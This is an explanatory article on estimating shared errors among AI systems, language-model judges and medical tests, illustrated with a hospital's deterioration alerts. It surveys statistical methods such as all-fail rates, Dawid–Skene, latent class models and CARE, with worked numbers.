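They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A hospital that used a model similar to those on its panel to mark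 the panel's answers would therefore tend to miss errors that the judge and the panel share.

### Shared difficulty and what remains

All these chance corrections assume that an independent system errs on a random subset of cases, so they count shared difficulty as similarity.

If the hospital can sort patients by difficulty, it can work out how much of the overlap difficulty explains. In the earlier example with 50 hard patients and 50 easy ones, difficulty alone raised the expected number of joint misses from 4 to about 6.25. If the alerts actually share 10, then chance explains 4, difficulty explains another 2.25, and the remaining 3.75 need some other explanation. In general,

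excess joint misses = covariance of the two miss rates across groups + average covariance of the errors within groups

where both terms are multiplied by the number of patients. The grouping has to come from something other than the alerts' own errors, such as disagreement among doctors, or the first term will absorb any flaw that all the alerts share.

Researchers who lack an outside measure of difficulty usually estimate it from the answers and accept this risk. The simplest model, the Rasch model, sets the log odds that system m is right on case i to θₘ + βᵢ, the system's ability plus the easiness of the case. Jo and colleagues use a more flexible version. They subtract the predicted probability of a right answer from the actual result (1 or 0) and correlate the remainders between systems. They repeat this with simpler baselines, including one that allows for differences in ability but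 not in difficulty. The remaining correlation is larger with those baselines, so an error correlation means little unless its author states the baseline.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a way to examine the remainder in more detail. It places every system and every case on a common map and adds a term to the Rasch model for the distance between them. With ability and easiness held fixed, a system is more likely to be right about cases close to it. Two alerts that were far from the same patients on the map would share a weakness that overall difficulty doesn't explain.

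Researchers can also separate a system's errors into parts by asking it the same question many times. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions about quantities that people can only estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's overall bias, its average error on that question, and a remainder specific to one answer. The remainders were practically uncorrelated within a team of copies of one model, so by the usual definition the copies were independent given the question.

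That independence did little to reduce the error. For a typical model, the average error on a question, which all copies share, made up about 91% of the variance, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question.

Different models also erred on the same questions in the same direction. Their average errors had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed every model's tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Wrong answers in the key could produce the same pattern, but the researchers flagged only 5.5% of the questions as possibly having one, and leaving those questions out changed the results little.

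### Average error minus diversity

When a panel averages risk scores, there is an exact relation between its error and the spread of its members' scores. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for squared error. If qᵢ is the score from system i, q̄ is the average score and y is the correct value, then for any single case

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

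The panel's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread around the panel's answer. For example, if a patient will deteriorate (y = 1) and three alerts score her 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, their average squared error is 0.117 and their spread is 0.027, so the panel's error is 0.090. If the scores are instead 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the average error is 0.812 and the spread is only 0.002, so averaging barely reduces the error.

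Krogh and Vedelsby call the spread "ambiguity" and point out that calculating it doesn't require the right answers. The hospital could do so on the day of admission. Because the panel's squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the ambiguity. A large spread therefore means that some members are badly wrong, but members can also be badly wrong when the spread is small, as the second patient shows.

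It is tempting to conclude that a panel should be as diverse as possible. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, explain why this is a mistake. They consider what happens on average over the possible training sets, and prove that

expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias is how far a system's central prediction lies from the best possible one, and variance is how much its predictions change with the training data. More diversity lowers the panel's error only if bias and variance stay the same, and changes that make systems more diverse often raise them too. In one experiment on recognising handwritten digits, a panel of small neural networks was more diverse than a panel of larger ones, but the panel of larger networks did better because each network in it was much more accurate.

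The same result holds for several other scoring methods if the panel combines its members' predictions in the matching way. Squared error requires the ordinary average. Cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, requires a geometric average of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

Majority votes don't fit this scheme. Suppose three alerts split two to one. If the two are right, the average member's error is 1/3 and the vote's is 0, so voting lowers the error by 1/3. If the two are wrong, the average member's error is 2/3 and the vote's is 1, so voting raises it by 1/3. The split is the same in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that no measure of disagreement alone can give how much voting changes the error, whatever rule combines the votes, because the change always depends on the right answer.

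In the earlier example with 25 very hard patients, a majority vote of three alerts misses more of the hard patients than a single alert does (68% compared with 62%), but fewer of the 75 easier ones (1% compared with 6%).

### How well diversity indices predict a panel's accuracy

Engineers want an index for choosing which systems to combine. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested ten candidates, including disagreement, the joint miss rate, phi, kappa and several measures for whole panels of systems. All ten are calculated from each system's record of right and wrong answers.

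They first simulated panels in which every member was about equally accurate and every pair about equally dependent. Every index predicted the gain over the best member very well, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 in size. (A rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 or −1 when one follows exactly from the other.)

They then dropped the requirement that pairs be equally dependent and listed all 563 ways in which three systems could each get 18 of 30 cases right. Eight of the indices now had a rank correlation of only 0.52 with the majority vote's accuracy. One of these panels had a slightly negative average error correlation and no case that all three systems got wrong, yet its majority vote was right on 17 cases, one fewer than each system alone.

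The results were worse on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 panels of three simple classifiers from measurements of breast tissue samples from 569 patients, giving each member a different subset of the measurements. The correlations between the indices and the majority vote's gain over the best member ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute value. The correlation for the joint miss rate had the wrong sign, as panels with more joint misses gained slightly more, perhaps because weak members leave more room for improvement. The gains were small, which makes them hard to predict, but a hospital choosing between decent products would face the same difficulty.

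Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers. Only the joint miss rate and a measure of how unevenly errors fall across cases correlated reasonably well with the results of majority voting. This did not surprise them, because both measures are indirectly connected to the panel's accuracy. An index that works because it partly measures accuracy is of little use when the right answers are known, since the hospital can run the vote on past cases and count its errors.

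### Pairs do not determine the all-fail rate

The indices do poorly partly because many of them average over pairs, while the result of a vote depends on which systems err together on each case. If three systems each err on half of all cases and every pair has zero error correlation, the all-fail rate, β, can still vary.

| How the errors fall | β | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1/8 | 1/2 |
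| No system errs on 1/4 of cases, and exactly two err on 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Exactly one system errs on 3/4 of cases, and all three err on 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the second and third rows, errors are spread equally across the systems. In every row, any two systems err together on 1/4 of cases, as independent systems would. The panel whose systems most often all err together also has the most accurate majority vote.

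The same thing can happen with the hospital's alerts. If each of the three misses 20 patients and every pair shares 10 misses, the number of patients whom all three miss can be anything from 0 to 10. If all three miss the same 10, the majority vote misses only those 10, half as many as a single alert. If the three have no miss in common, exactly two alerts miss each of 30 patients, so the majority vote misses 30, one and a half times as many as a single alert. The miss rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

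Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the systems with error rates of one half to prove that no statistic calculated from pairs of systems, including latent correlations, can determine β for three or more systems. The hospital therefore has to count the cases that every system gets wrong.

The all-fail rate β also limits the accuracy of any rule that always outputs some member's answer, as a vote does. The rule's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, because there is no right answer to choose when every member is wrong. It can therefore exceed the best member's accuracy by at most that member's error rate minus β. For the three alerts with ten shared misses, that is 20 − 10.1, or 9.9 patients. The limit doesn't apply to a system that works out a new answer from the members' reasoning.

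### Joint failures of 67 language models

Chen measured all-fail rates for up to 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. MATH-500 and MATH-Hard contain math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0 to 8.1) |
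| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3 to 7.3) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6 to 17.6) |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (0 to 3) |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2 to 22.0) |

On MATH-500, the best single model answered 83.6% of the problems correctly. Choosing perfectly among the 67 models for each problem would have raised this to 94.8%.

Predictions based on pairwise correlations underestimated how often all the models would fail together (β). The average latent correlation on MATH-500 was 0.78. With that correlation, a statistical model with one shared, normally distributed factor predicts a β of 2.1%, and using a separate correlation for each pair raises the prediction only to 2.3%. The actual rate was about 2.5 times the 2.1% prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4 times. In random subsets of the models, the predicted and actual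 rates did not differ for pairs, but the gap between them grew as the subsets got larger.

Chen explains the growth with a simple model. Every system fails on a share π of cases, and on the rest each system errs independently with probability α. The all-fail rate for m systems is then

β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ

As m grows, the second term vanishes but π remains. The hospital's ten shared misses among its 100 patients have exactly this form, with π = 0.1 and α = 1/9. In a model with a bell-shaped factor and a latent correlation below 1, β instead falls to zero as the panel grows, so the model's prediction gets worse.

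Using the wrong kind of correlation makes the gap look far larger. The ordinary error correlation on MATH-500 was 0.53. If this value is used in a formula that needs a latent correlation, the formula gives a β of 0.16%, about 32 times too low. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

The 2.5-fold gap depends on only 17 questions. A wrong entry in the answer key can make every model seem to fail, so a few such entries would greatly affect the result. If five of the 17 were faulty, removing them would lower β to 3.7%. The size of the gap also varies with the method of comparison. On MATH-Hard it was 8.3-fold, but 3.3-fold if the prediction used the same latent correlation as on MATH-500. The gap was in the same direction on all three mathematics and programming tests, which is better evidence than any one of these ratios.

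The rate of joint failure depended heavily on the answer format. The models never all failed the same multiple-choice GPQA question. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all 18 models failed on 10 of the 79 questions that had a complete set of graded answers (β = 12.7%). A written answer counted as correct if a majority of five language models accepted it. Requiring all five to accept it raised β to 24.1%, and requiring only one lowered it to 3.8%.

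Guessing probably explains much of the difference. A model that guesses at random gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. If 18 such models guessed independently, they would all be wrong on only 0.6% of questions. A low all-fail rate on a multiple-choice test may therefore only reflect lucky guesses, and identifying which model guessed correctly requires knowing the answer.

An alert can also catch deteriorating patients by chance. An alert that sounded for a random 10% of patients would catch 10% of those about to deteriorate. With 20 independent alerts like this, only 12% of deteriorating patients would trigger no alarm, even though none of the alerts can predict deterioration. The hospital should therefore compare all-fail rates only between panels with similar numbers of false alarms.

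### How many cases the measurements need

With 100 deteriorating patients, the hospital's estimate of the error correlation would be rough. For the two alerts that each miss 20 patients and share 10 of those misses, the estimate is 0.375, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.60. With 1,000 deteriorating patients and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.30 to 0.45.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculates confidence intervals for kappa by bootstrapping. An analyst draws cases at random from the data, with replacement, recalculates kappa, and repeats this many times to see how much kappa varies. Many of the published comparisons the paper re-examined, between AI vision systems and brains or human behaviour, were statistically unreliable. It recommends at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%, because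 very accurate systems make too few errors to compare. A hospital can lower a system's accuracy in a test by choosing harder cases, but it can't control how hard its actual patients are to diagnose, and it would not want less accurate alerts.

Measuring rare joint failures takes even more data. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) advises developers to choose the number of test cases based on how wide an interval they can accept. For a given number of cases, the interval is narrowest when the rate is close to 0 or 1, but for a rare failure it may still be wide compared with the rate itself. The interval for MATH-500 is only about 5 percentage points wide, yet its upper end is 2.7 times its lower end.

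The relative precision of a rare failure rate depends on the number of failures, not the number of cases. With K failures, the standard error is roughly 1/√K of the rate, or about 24% for the 17 failures on MATH-500. Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 100 failures.

| True all-fail rate | Deteriorating patients needed | Time at 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 9 months |
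| 5% | 1,800 | 18 months |
| 0.8% (three independent alerts) | 12,000 | 10 years |

Showing that a rate is low takes less data than measuring it. If no patient among 300 goes undetected by all three alerts, the hospital can be 95% confident that β is below 1%. Observing 300 patients would take three months, but a single joint miss among them would prevent the hospital from drawing that conclusion. If the alerts are independent, with a β of 0.8%, at least one joint miss will occur about nine times in ten.

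Pooling patients from many hospitals is the obvious way to get enough cases. The comparison of six warning scores by Edelson and colleagues included about 16,700 stays with a recorded deterioration, which would be enough to measure even the smallest rate in the table if the records could be trusted.

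## Estimating shared error without a trusted outcome

The hospital has no trusted outcomes to check the alerts against, and treatment has altered the records that might have served instead. It does have the alerts' votes, and neither delay nor treatment can distort these data if an analyst uses only each alert's first vote on each patient. Statisticians have estimated error rates from such votes since the 1970s, but the standard methods assume that the errors are independent, and the hospital wants to find out whether they are.

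### Error rates from votes alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known procedure for patient records in which observers make errors and nobody knows the right answer. It alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating the error rates. For the three alerts, it would work like this:

1. Guess which patients would deteriorate, for example by taking the majority vote.
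2. Treat the guess as the truth, and calculate each alert's miss rate and false-alarm rate and the share of patients who would deteriorate.
3. Use those rates to calculate each patient's probability of deteriorating, given the votes on her.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guess, until the numbers stop changing.

Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, calls step 2 the M-step and step 3 the E-step.

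Suppose the alerts miss patients independently, and each also sounds for 10% of the 900 patients who would stay well. In an average month, all three alerts sound for 52 patients, two for 63, one for 228 and none for 657. The majority vote classifies 115 patients as deteriorating. Measured against that vote, each alert misses 18% and has a false-alarm rate of 8.6%. Step 3 then gives a patient with two alarms a 70% chance of deteriorating. After more rounds, still without any outcome data, this settles at 61%, and the other estimates settle at their true values of 100 deteriorating patients, a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

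This works because accurate alerts tend to sound for the same patients. If the errors are independent given the patient's true condition, the covariance of two alerts' votes is

π(1 − π)d₁d₂

where π is the share of patients who would deteriorate, and d is how much more often an alert sounds for those patients than for the others. Here it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.044. An alert that sounds at random has a d of 0 and no covariance with the others. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, describe the underlying idea as treating a high correlation between two classifiers as strong evidence that both are accurate. Somebody still has to assume that the alerts do better than chance, because the votes would look the same if the two groups of patients swapped labels and every alert were usually wrong.

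The procedure can also give implausible results. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* notes that the procedure often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's own paper.

### Two tests in two populations

With only two alerts, the votes contain too little information to estimate the alerts' error rates. The shares of the four possible vote patterns add up to 1, so the hospital has only three independent numbers to estimate five unknowns: the share of patients who would deteriorate, and each alert's miss rate and false-alarm rate.

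The Hui–Walter model, published in 1980, solves this by adding a second population with a different share of ill people. As Spencer (2008) explains in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, if each test has the same error rates in both populations, the only new unknown is the second population's share of ill people. The analyst then has six numbers for six unknowns. The hospital could apply the model to a medical and a surgical ward, provided each alert has the same error rates in both. That is doubtful if one ward has more patients who are hard to judge.

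Spencer describes an application to 411 American trials for burglary or car theft, in which researchers had both the jury's verdict and the judge's opinion. The two crimes served as the two populations. The model estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges would have acquitted about 1%. The estimated rate at which judges would have convicted innocent defendants was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

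The Hui–Walter method also requires the two tests to err independently given the truth. All six numbers from the data are used to estimate the six unknowns, so none are left to check this assumption. A judge and a jury hear the same evidence, so misleading testimony could easily fool both.

### When the alerts miss the same patients

In every row of the table below, each alert misses 20 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate and has a 10% false-alarm rate. Only the pattern of misses changes. The last three columns give the estimates that Dawid and Skene's method would produce from the average monthly votes.

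| Actual pattern of misses | Estimated number who would deteriorate | Estimated miss rate, first two alerts | Estimated miss rate, third alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| All three alerts miss the same 10 patients | 90.5 | 11% | 11% |
| Only the first two alerts share those 10 misses | 87.3 | 10% | 20% |

When all three alerts share ten misses, the procedure treats those patients as healthy because no alert sounded for them. It then makes each alert look almost twice as good as it is, and estimates that all three miss only about 0.1 deteriorating patients a month, when the true number is 10.1. These estimates reproduce the observed votes exactly, so checking the model's fit would not expose the mistake.

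The last row could lead the hospital to drop the third alert, which is the one it most needs. The procedure ranks this alert last even though it catches eight of the ten patients whom the other two miss. Because the first two alerts agree so often, the procedure overestimates their accuracy and counts most of the third alert's extra catches as false alarms.

Real tests have produced errors of this size. Spencer reports a comparison on 666 people who took three hearing tests and had a trusted diagnosis.

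| Hearing test | Miss rate, from agreement | Miss rate, from the diagnosis | False-positive rate, from agreement | False-positive rate, from the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.9% | 33.6% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| Second | 23.8% | 37.5% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| Third | 10.2% | 24.9% | 31.2% | 53.7% |

In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derived exact formulas for estimating three tests' error rates from how often the tests agree. They warn that these formulas "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent.

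In another of Spencer's examples, researchers asked 954 university graduates, in three wordings, whether they had ever received a failing grade. University records showed that 26.2% of those who had failed a course did not admit it when first asked. Estimating the same rate from agreement among the answers gave only 2.1%. Presumably many of the same people forgot or hid the grade each time, so their answers were consistent but wrong.

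These estimates tend to be too low because the method divides people into the two hidden groups that best explain the answers and measures errors against those groups rather than the truth. Spencer describes a proof by Uebersax that a test's error rates measured this way cannot exceed its true ones if two conditions hold. The test's two estimated error rates must add up to no more than 1, and once a person's hidden group is known, her true condition must add no information about her results. Spencer extends the proof to some models in which error rates vary from person to person.

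Gorbett and colleagues tested the procedure on language models that judged whether claims were true. They used it to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would accept the same false claim. The actual rate exceeded the estimated limit for 51 of 78 pairs on claims about film reviews, but for only 9 of 105 pairs on simple factual statements. The method can therefore work reasonably well on some tasks, but we can't tell which ones from the votes alone.

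### Different explanations for the same votes

An analyst who doubts independence can add some form of dependence to the model. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that choosing the wrong form can bias the estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is. With only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which form is right.

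Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) explain the two main competing models in *Latent Class Analysis*. One gives each patient an unobserved, normally distributed trait that makes every test more or less likely to be positive. The other assumes that the tests always classify the healthiest and the most severely ill patients correctly but may misclassify the rest. Koukounari and colleagues report that it is usually very hard to tell the two models apart with ten tests or fewer.

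More alerts don't always solve the problem. Suppose the same ten patients trigger none of the alerts, however many the hospital buys. With enough alerts, the hospital might notice that more patients trigger no alert than independent errors would predict. If it assumes the extra patients are unusually healthy, as the second model does, it will conclude that 90 patients would deteriorate and that each alert misses 10 of them. If those ten patients would in fact deteriorate and every alert misses them, the total is 100 and each alert misses 20. Both explanations predict the same votes for any number of alerts.

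Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, show how much assumptions about related errors can matter. They reanalysed test results from 320 patients with fever in Thailand for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Each patient had a culture, which grows the bacteria from a sample, and four antibody tests. Keddie and colleagues fitted six models that differed only in which tests could have related errors, and in which patients. All six assumed that a positive culture was never wrong.

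| Tests whose errors may be related | Infected people the culture detects | Uninfected people the ELISA antibody test clears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 97% |
| Two antibody tests, in infected people (first pair) | 62% | 98% |
| Two antibody tests, in infected people (second pair) | 62% | 97% |
| All antibody tests, in infected people | 60% | 97% |
| All antibody tests, in uninfected people | 74% | 88% |
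| All antibody tests, in both groups | 67% | 95% |

The last model predicted the data best, but the two above it did nearly as well. The estimates from these three models of the share of infections that the culture detects are 60%, 74% and 67%. Their intervals are wide and overlap, but they leave out some of the uncertainty because each is calculated as if its model had the right form of dependence.

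Treating one imperfect test as the truth would still be a mistake. Keddie and colleagues compared this approach with assuming that tests err independently, using simulations in which a culture test missed about a third of infections. Treating the culture as perfect underestimated the antibody tests' specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, by 10 to 20 percentage points. Wrongly assuming independence was much less harmful overall, although the effect on a single estimate could be severe. When errors were correlated among infected people, assuming independence produced a 95% interval for the culture's specificity that contained the true value in only 8% of simulations.

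Albert and Dodd later proposed getting trusted results for a subset of patients and analysing them together with the other patients' results. Koukounari and colleagues found this necessary when few people have the disease, because the models then fitted poorly. Hospital deterioration is also fairly uncommon, but no laboratory test can show what would have happened to a patient without treatment, so that outcome is harder to check than an infection.

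### Models that look for shared sources

With a larger panel, an analyst can look for groups of systems whose errors are related. Jaffe and colleagues assume that each classifier learned from one of several hidden "teachers". In their model, classifiers with the same teacher may share its mistakes, while those with different teachers err independently given the true answer.

Their test uses the covariances of the votes. If four classifiers all have different teachers, then

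r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₄ × r₃₂

where r₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second classifiers' votes, and so on. For each pair of classifiers, the method measures how far this equation is from holding and adds up the differences over all choices of the other two. Pairs with large totals probably share a teacher. Jaffe and colleagues applied it to a competition to detect mutations in DNA, in which laboratories worldwide had supplied more than 100 classifiers. Without any answers, it found strong dependence of the kind that the known answers later confirmed.

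The hospital can't use this test because it has only three alerts. Even 20 alerts would not be enough if they all missed the same ten patients and were otherwise alike, because every pair would have the same covariance and the equation would hold. The method can detect groups that share more errors than the rest of the panel, but not an error that the whole panel shares. If all the classifiers had a single teacher, their votes would fit the original independence model with the teacher's answers in place of the truth, so no one could tell from the votes whether the teacher was right.

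In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate the true quality of an answer from biases that may be shared by a panel of language models grading it, such as a preference for long answers. Their method models the relationships among the judges' scores as the result of a few hidden factors that affect many judges, plus direct links between particular judges. It treats one factor as the quality of the answer and the others as confounders.

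Instead of assuming that judges are independent, CARE assumes that few of them are directly linked to one another and that the hidden factors affect them in sufficiently different ways. For yes-or-no qualities, the method also needs three groups of judges that are independent of one another once the quality and the confounder are known. An analyst must then decide which factor is quality. The default is the factor that accounts for the most shared variation, but Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when that choice may be wrong.

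CARE's assumption that the strongest shared factor is the truth could easily be wrong for deterioration alerts. If the alerts all respond to the tests doctors order when they suspect an illness, the strongest shared factor may be the doctors' suspicion rather than the patient's condition. CARE would then treat that suspicion as the truth and find few errors in alerts that followed it.

CARE can help where its assumptions hold well enough. Zhao and colleagues tested it with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On six scoring tasks, it had the lowest error of all the methods they compared, on average about 13% lower than a majority vote. The table gives the accuracy on the other six tasks, in which the judges answered yes or no or chose between two answers.

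| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The second version, which relies on three independent groups of judges, beat the majority vote on all six tasks. The first version and Dawid–Skene each did worse than the majority vote on three tasks. Dawid–Skene was about 15 percentage points worse on two of them, so correcting votes with a model that doesn't suit the panel can be much less accurate than simply taking the majority vote.

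### Estimates that cannot be right

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses impossible estimates to detect related errors among classifiers. Three yes-or-no classifiers can produce eight vote patterns. If their errors are independent, the counts of these patterns leave only two possible sets of error rates, which an analyst can calculate with algebra. If the errors are related, the same formulas can give the square root of a negative number or, in diagnosis, a share of ill patients above 100%. A result like this shows that the classifiers' errors were not independent on that set of cases.

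Evaluating each classifier against the majority vote always produces error rates between 0 and 1, even when they are badly wrong, so the mistake can never be detected from an impossible rate.

Corrada-Emmanuel also uses a stricter check, which flags any estimate that contains an irrational square root. Such an estimate can't be exactly right, because every true error rate on a finite set of cases is a ratio of whole numbers. But the formulas assume that errors are exactly uncorrelated in those cases. Even when alerts err for unrelated reasons, their errors will usually overlap slightly more or less than expected in a given month, so a hospital that rejected every irrational estimate would reject almost every panel.

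Corrada-Emmanuel searched for nearly independent trios using these checks and a third based on equations that hold whatever the correlations are. The trios that passed sometimes gave estimates within 1% of the truth. However, even small correlations can cause large mistakes in the estimates near certain combinations of error rates.

A plausible estimate does not prove that errors are independent. With ten shared misses, the formulas give an estimate of 90.5 deteriorating patients in the hospital and a miss rate of 11%, both of which are possible.

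### Why the scores cannot settle the question

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no method can identify an error shared by a whole panel from its scores alone. Each system's score is the true value plus that system's error. If an analyst adds any amount h to the assumed true value of a case and subtracts h from every system's error, the scores stay the same:

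score = truth + error = (truth + h) + (error − h)

For example, suppose three alerts put a patient's risk at 10%, 20% and 30%. If her true risk is 20%, their errors are −10, 0 and +10 percentage points, and the average score is correct. If her true risk is 60%, their errors are −50, −40 and −30 points, and all three are far too low. The alerts differ from one another by the same amounts in both cases.

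The shift h can vary from case to case, so it can represent a serious error on one kind of patient and none on the rest. It does not change anything calculated from the scores, including their disagreement and correlations. More patients or a better algorithm would not help detect it, because explanations with and without the shift would fit the new scores equally well.

Afrin and Shihab's result is consistent with the methods that estimate error rates from votes, because it allows estimation with either an outside measure of the truth or extra assumptions about the errors. Dawid–Skene assumes that the errors are independent, and CARE assumes that quality is the strongest shared factor. Each method can work if its assumption is right, but the scores can't confirm that assumption.

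### How a faulty reference misleads

The hospital could use an outside reference, such as a reviewer's judgement of whether each patient was deteriorating, but the reference can also be wrong. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of malaria, where researchers evaluate new tests against expert microscopy, usually without knowing how accurate the microscopist is.

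A faulty reference can create shared errors that don't exist. Suppose two systems each err on 20% of cases, independently of each other, and the reference is wrong on 10%, independently of both. Each system then appears to err when it is wrong and the reference is right, or the other way round:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Both systems appear to err together on 10% of cases. In 3.6% both really are wrong and the reference is right. In the other 6.4%, both systems are right and the reference is wrong. The apparent error correlation is

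(0.10 − 0.26²)/(0.26 × 0.74) ≈ 0.17

although the true correlation is zero. The distortion gets worse as the systems improve, because more of their apparent errors are really the reference's mistakes. If both systems erred on only 5% of cases, the same reference would give them an apparent correlation of about 0.61.

Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for scores. If a reference has random errors unrelated to the systems' errors, measuring against it adds the variance of the reference's errors to the measured error covariance of every pair of systems. This looks exactly like an error that all the systems share. Comparing the systems with one another can't detect the problem, because their disagreement doesn't change.

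A faulty reference can also hide real shared errors. Suppose two systems learned from the same kind of record used as the reference, and reproduce all of its mistakes. Both are wrong on the 10% of cases where the reference is wrong, and each errs independently on a ninth of the rest, which brings each system's true error rate to 20%. The shared mistakes count as correct answers when scored against the reference.

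| | True value | Measured against the faulty reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems err independently of each other and of the reference** | | |
| Each system's error rate | 20% | 26% |
| Both systems wrong | 4% | 10% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.17 |
| **Systems reproduce the reference's mistakes** | | |
| Each system's error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Both systems wrong | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.01 |

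Both problems can occur at once, so a measured correlation of 0.17 could be too high or too low. An underestimate is more dangerous for a hospital, because it makes a fragile panel look accurate and diverse. It is also likely in medicine, where developers often train and test their systems on the same kind of record.

### Two references with unrelated errors

Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the first system's errors against one reference and the second system's errors against another, then calculating the covariance between them. A mistake in the first reference affects only the first system's apparent errors, so it no longer creates a false overlap. If the two references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the systems' errors, the estimated covariance is correct on average.

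For yes-or-no outcomes, the method removes the false correlation of 0.17 but also shrinks any real covariance. If each reference is wrong on 10% of cases, the real covariance is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The analyst can correct for this by dividing the estimate by that factor, but only if they know the references' error rates.

The main difficulty is finding two suitable references. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the references work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a separate AI judge. They confirmed it only on simulated data. When they compared two reference models from different families, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation makes it unlikely that both sets of ratings measured quality on the open-ended prompts.

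A hospital might check its AI system's alerts against two references: transfers to intensive care and a later review of patients' charts. But if treatment kept a patient well, both references could wrongly suggest that she would have stayed well without it. To deal with that error, the hospital needs evidence from patients whose treatment did not depend on the alerts, such as those in a trial.

### Contradictions as proof of error

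Sometimes a system's own answers prove that it is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with a contradictory one, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they might pair "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two." A model that accepts both claims has accepted a false one, even if nobody knows which one is false. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

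When each pair contains one true claim and one false claim, the share of pairs in which two models both accept both claims is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues call this share the consistency floor. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The real rate of shared error is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%, which can be calculated without an answer key.

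In the other four pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A model that flips a pair is wrong but consistent, so when both models flip the same pair, their answers look the same as confident agreement on the truth.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They read each model's judgement from its written answer or with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Four sets of claims had suitable contradictory pairs, and the table gives the range of results across them.

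| How researchers read the judgement | Shared error that the floor proved | Shared error in which both models flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 71–98% | 0–5% |
| Written answers, corrected for a bias towards yes | 30–78% | 1–29% |
| Probes trained on both claims in each pair | 5–77% | 1–73% |

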